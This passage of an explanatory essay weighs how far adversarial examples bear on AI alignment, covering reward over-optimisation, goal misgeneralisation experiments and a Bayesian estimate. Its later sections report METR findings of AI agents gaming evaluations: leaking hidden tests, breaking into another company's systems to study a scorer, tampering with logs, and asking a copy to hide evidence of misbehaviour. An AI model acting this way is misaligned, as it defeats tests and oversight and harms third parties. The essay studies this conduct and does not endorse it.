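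In the selection example, this changes both the share of bad plans and the number of plans considered. A system with decent aims would seldom propose a plan whose only merit is a mistaken rating, and it would have no reason to consider a million plans and take the highest-rated one. Turner concludes that designers should avoid building systems that propose plans to please an evaluator, rather than try to build an evaluator that no search can fool.

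The argument works well against step 5 as a law about intelligent systems, but less well against step 5 as a description of training. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained almost certainly had no plan to deceive a reward model, yet their true quality fell because the training program kept whatever scored well. FAR.AI's researchers likewise note that the adversary may simply be gradient descent. Developers who use best-of-n sampling also build the kind of search that Turner advises against, although they usually keep n small.

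Turner's reply therefore applies mainly to a system that has finished training and acts on its own. The outcome then depends on which aims the training produced. A policy that learned to write long answers for a flawed reward model might value thoroughness, length or approval, since all three would have earned the same score.

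## What the finding leaves open about misaligned goals

An image classifier has no goals that training could get wrong. It labels each picture separately, retains nothing between pictures, and affects the world only if a person or another program acts on the label. A sceptic can therefore accept every experiment on altered photographs and still object that these experiments concern a network's perception, while the worry about advanced AI concerns what a system will try to do.

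### A strawberry picker that goes wrong

Suppose a grower trains a robot to pick ripe strawberries. One network recognises fruit in the camera's pictures. During training, a reward model scores the baskets the robot brings back. The reward model was trained on people's judgements of other baskets. This robot can fail in at least three ways.

A strawberry-picking robot may misread the scene. If a red plastic tag hangs among the leaves and the recognition network labels it a ripe strawberry, the robot picks it. The robot's goal is still to pick ripe strawberries, and with a correct label it would have left the tag alone.

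The reward model may score outcomes wrongly. If it gives high scores to any basket that looks red from above, training will favour a robot that fills baskets with leaves under a single layer of berries. The robot would do this even though the recognition network labels the leaves correctly, because the scores reward it.

The robot may also skilfully pursue the wrong goal even though every label and score in training was right. In the training field, ripe berries grew only on the south side of each row, so picking ripe berries and clearing the south side earned the same scores. In a new field where the ripe berries grow on the north side, the robot still steers around the water pipes and handles the fruit gently, but it fills its baskets with green berries from the south side. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its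 designers did not intend.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misspecification as a training objective failing to capture what people want, as with the baskets of leaves. It stresses that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is perfect, and that one system can have both problems.

These failures need different remedies. A better recognition network would stop the robot from picking tags, but it would not change the scores that rewarded a basket of leaves, and it might make the south-side robot worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues that if a system that plans ahead has a biased idea of which outcomes are good, a better model of the world lets it plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

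An altered photograph shows that a network can misread its input. Sticking a faintly patterned film on a green strawberry so that the recognition network labels it ripe would repeat the panda experiment in a field. The finding applies to wrong scoring only by extension, and the evidence for that extension comes from the experiments on over-optimised reward models. It does not apply to the robot that learned to pick south-side berries instead of ripe ones, because its networks could resist every perturbation and it would still pick green berries.

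### Claims about catastrophe that a classifier cannot test

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe usually assume that the system will keep a goal for a long time. They also assume it will gather money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal, and resist being switched off or retrained, because either would stop it from reaching its goal. These are claims about how a system acts over many steps in a world that responds to it. A classifier labels an image in one step, so its mistake on an altered photograph is not evidence for or against them.

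The claims therefore need other support, and some people who take AI risk seriously find that support weak. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the classic arguments relied too much on abstract concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. According to some of them, an advanced system will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to do so. Garfinkel replied that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet nobody should expect to fly in such a plane. The process that produces a technology matters more than how many of its possible designs have a given feature.

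Garfinkel also used image recognition as evidence for the other side. Machine learning produces systems that recognise faces well without any written rule, so perhaps it can also produce systems that understand human preferences. The network that mislabelled the panda is a fair example, since it had learned to sort photographs into a thousand classes. Anyone who treats its mistake as evidence about learned values should treat its success as evidence too. Soares would have accepted the success, since he worried about unusual outcomes. But Garfinkel's point shows that the panda picture is only part of the evidence from image networks about learning from examples.

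### The rules of the perturbation game

Researchers within the field also criticised its work on defences. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argued that most of this work studied unrealistic attack scenarios.

In the usual setup, an attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change each pixel value by at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier then mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of them presented as security research. They compared the rules with what real attackers do. A spammer writes a message from scratch and only needs to keep the advertisement in it. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The group looked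 for a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool with a change people could not detect, and found no compelling case.

The best-known motivating example, the subtly altered stop sign, did badly under this test. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars must also cope with signs blown down by the wind.

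Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence may give little protection against attacks it was not designed for. Madry and colleagues had trained a handwritten-digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. Gilmer's group changed only background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke. A person could still read each digit easily, but the classifier got none of them right. They also tried a cruder attack that needed no knowledge of the network, drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. Half the time, they found an error within six tries.

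A defence can help a simple attacker. Many defences make a network err more often on ordinary pictures, so someone who submits such pictures until one is misclassified, which the group called the test set attack, will succeed sooner. Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection. He thought that how often errors occur by chance matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

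Gilmer and colleagues granted that there are still several reasons to study small perturbations that have nothing to do with security. Learned functions can fail in different ways from people or ordinary software, and accuracy on held-out pictures may not reveal such failures. Small perturbations also give researchers an easy way to test a network on new inputs, because the original label still applies. Goodfellow added that the work could expose basic shortcomings of deep networks. He and his co-authors had meant the small-perturbation task as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the toy measure directly, and they did not seem to carry over.

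This criticism removes the attacker with an invisible perturbation, but the argument about goals never needed one. Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. That is close to step 5, in which a search for high scores finds the errors in a learned goal. However, their digit experiment weakens the hope that solving small perturbations would be good practice for protecting a learned goal, because a network can withstand them and still fail on another harmless-looking change.

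Around the same time, some people in AI safety discussed a different gap, between the systems of the day and those that might one day be dangerous. Safety methods built for present networks may not apply if, for example, future AI does not learn by adjusting weights along a gradient, or keeps learning after people start to use it. As with the objection about perception, the worry is that a result about one kind of system may not carry over to another, but here the difference is between present and future systems, not between perception and goals. This is a stronger reason to doubt remedies than to doubt warnings, because a future system could have the same weakness for other reasons. So far the gap is small, since the agents that caused concern in 2026 are still neural networks that learned by gradient descent.

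### Skilful agents with the wrong goal

The first experiments to show goal misgeneralisation in trained networks used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training always stood at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin on the way.

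The reward was correct throughout, since the agent got it only for the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not learn the difference from the rewards. To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The agent had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. It was highest next to the wall, yet the agent ran straight past the wall. One training run had therefore given two parts of the agent different wrong goals.

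Other games gave similar results:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner after the researchers had moved the cheese.
- An agent that had learned to seek a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent got its reward for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

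Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in a new setting:

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed habits d of p(τ | d)·η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. The first line gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second gives it if the agent is only following a fixed rule. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation when the true reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second. The group tested this on a small grid where they knew the answer. An agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed. One that had memorised its moves and got stuck from a new starting point had about a 7% chance.

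The researchers concede that the sums are too large to calculate for any complicated environment. The definition also shows why it is hard to judge whether a classifier has a goal. A single label is a path one step long, and assuming a goal predicts it no better than assuming a habit. Langosco and colleagues similarly said that failures of skill are difficult to separate from failures of purpose in image classification, citing the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features.

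*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed a failure of capability and a failure of goals in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a second character, the expert, that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and achieved nothing, much as a classifier fails on a picture it cannot read. When they replaced the expert with a character that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and repeatedly lost reward, although it could see each loss. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

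The best reason for treating wrong goals as a separate danger is that a competent system with the wrong goal can steer towards outcomes that chance would rarely produce. A confused system mostly does nothing useful, and any harm it causes is accidental.

Shah and colleagues also found the pattern without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?"

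Their definition requires only that the system could achieve the intended goal after a little tuning, and that its actual behaviour fits some other goal. The system need not represent a goal internally or want anything, so even a classifier can qualify. In one study they cite, every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it, and the network learned to detect snow. The tank story would qualify as well. The panda picture is a borderline case. If the perturbation exploits a bug specific to one network, the network is not doing any other task well, and the failure is one of skill. If it reverses a non-robust feature, the network is competently sorting pictures by patterns that matched the labels in training and no longer do. But calling this a goal does not bring the panda error any closer to a catastrophe, because a classifier that detects a pattern does not act to seek it out.

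These experiments also have limits. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, found that an agent that ignores the coin would still bump into it 55.5% of the time, and that an ordinary trained agent reached it only 3.63 percentage points more often. This supports the claim that the ordinary agent was not looking for the coin, but that agent still got more than half of the available reward while pursuing the wrong goal. The paper also describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, and went back for the coin where the ordinary agent got stuck.

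Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by varying the training, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels. Shah and colleagues fixed it by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Both remedies required someone to know that the coin's position mattered. To do the same for an advanced system, designers would have to think of every feature that stays constant in training but might later change. The snow and tank cases suggest that people miss such features even in simple tasks.

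Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. None of these agents tried to gain power or prevent its own correction. The researchers do describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise.

### Systems that cheat and know it

More recent evidence comes from systems in use. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined cases in which models cheated on its tests. From the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, it concluded that they knew the cheating went against what their users wanted and did it anyway. This is nearly the reverse of the panda experiment, in which the network answered "gibbon" because it misidentified the picture.

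In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

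The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

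METR considers none of these figures reliable. It also learned of incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggests that people would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. This position is reasonable, but it makes the evidence hard to use, because both more and less cheating can be grounds for concern.

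In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that within four hours the agents had a method for cheating on any task. They then spent days working out how to make the scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared message board.

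This bears on step 5 in a way that altered photographs could not. In the earlier experiments on reward models, the policy did not need any concept of a scorer. Here the agents reasoned about the scorer, studied it and broke into another company's systems to learn more. They also kept at it for days and gained access to computers as a means to an end. These are at least small versions of two behaviours assumed in arguments about catastrophe.

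The evidence has important gaps. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheated in its June test. That test also focused more on abilities than aims, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. In the July incident, the agents had been told to hack something, and the investigators estimated that roughly a third of the targets were impossible to break in the intended way. The investigators could not question the model that was responsible for most of the incident. They also found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people, as opposed to the automated scorer.

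Nobody yet knows which failure this was. Training may have rewarded successful cheating, which would mean the scores were wrong, as with the basket of leaves. Or the scores may have been right, and the agents may have learned to satisfy graders because that had always coincided with doing the task. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

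### What the panda picture was worth in 2015

A reader who saw the panda picture in 2015 had none of this later evidence. How far it should have changed his mind about AI risk depends on a comparison. Let "alignment is hard" mean that ordinary training, improved in ordinary ways, will not reliably make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives:

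odds after = odds before × P(finding, if alignment is hard) / P(finding, if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose a reader began with a 20% belief that alignment is hard, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the finding was 1.5 times as likely when alignment is hard, the odds rise to 0.375 and the belief to 27%. If it was only 1.05 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.2625 and the belief to 21%. People who disagree about how much the panda example should change this belief therefore need to argue about the likelihood ratio.

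Much of the excitement about adversarial examples came from their strangeness, which is a poor guide to what they imply. The finding supports the view that alignment is hard only to the extent that it was more likely if that view is true than if it is false. A reader who would have given it a 6% chance if alignment is hard and a 4% chance if it is not would have been astonished either way, and his ratio is 1.5. A reader who would have given it 90% and 86% would not have been surprised, and his ratio is about 1.05.

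The explanations that researchers later found mostly suggest that adversarial examples are weak evidence that alignment is hard. Small changes adding up over many inputs, the geometry of small error rates, and the vulnerability of untrained networks would all be the same if alignment were easy. The relabelling experiment points the other way, since a system that learns a goal could also pick up patterns that people do not care about.

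The finding probably matters to alignment mainly through learned scores. Suppose that the panda picture raised a reader's belief that a search can find serious errors in a learned reward model from 50% to 85%, a large change. His belief that alignment is hard then depends on how much those errors matter to it:

| Chance that alignment is hard if learned scores have such errors | Chance if they do not | Belief before | Belief after | Implied ratio |
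|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 21% | 1.07 |
| 25% | 15% | 20% | 23.5% | 1.23 |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 27% | 1.48 |

To reach 27%, the reader must think that errors in learned scores make hard alignment three times as likely. Someone might well have thought this if they expected designers to build powerful systems that search freely for the highest learned score. The CoinRun results are evidence against it, because they show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from scores that are entirely correct. Correct scores would therefore not make alignment easy, and the first two columns should be closer together. Limiting the search and collecting new human judgements during training also reduce the damage that errors in the scores can do.

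Counting the related results separately would also have been a mistake. Transfer between networks, the bred images and the panda picture might each seem worth a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and multiplying the three would raise a 20% belief to 46%. But the results have overlapping causes, so a reader who knew about one should have expected the others to some extent. Garfinkel's argument implies that the reader should also have weighed these results against the same networks' unexpected success at recognising objects.

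A likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.2 seems about right for 2015, which would have moved the reader from 20% to 22% or 23%. The finding justified a much larger increase in confidence in the narrower belief that a high score from a learned model may not mean what its designers think.
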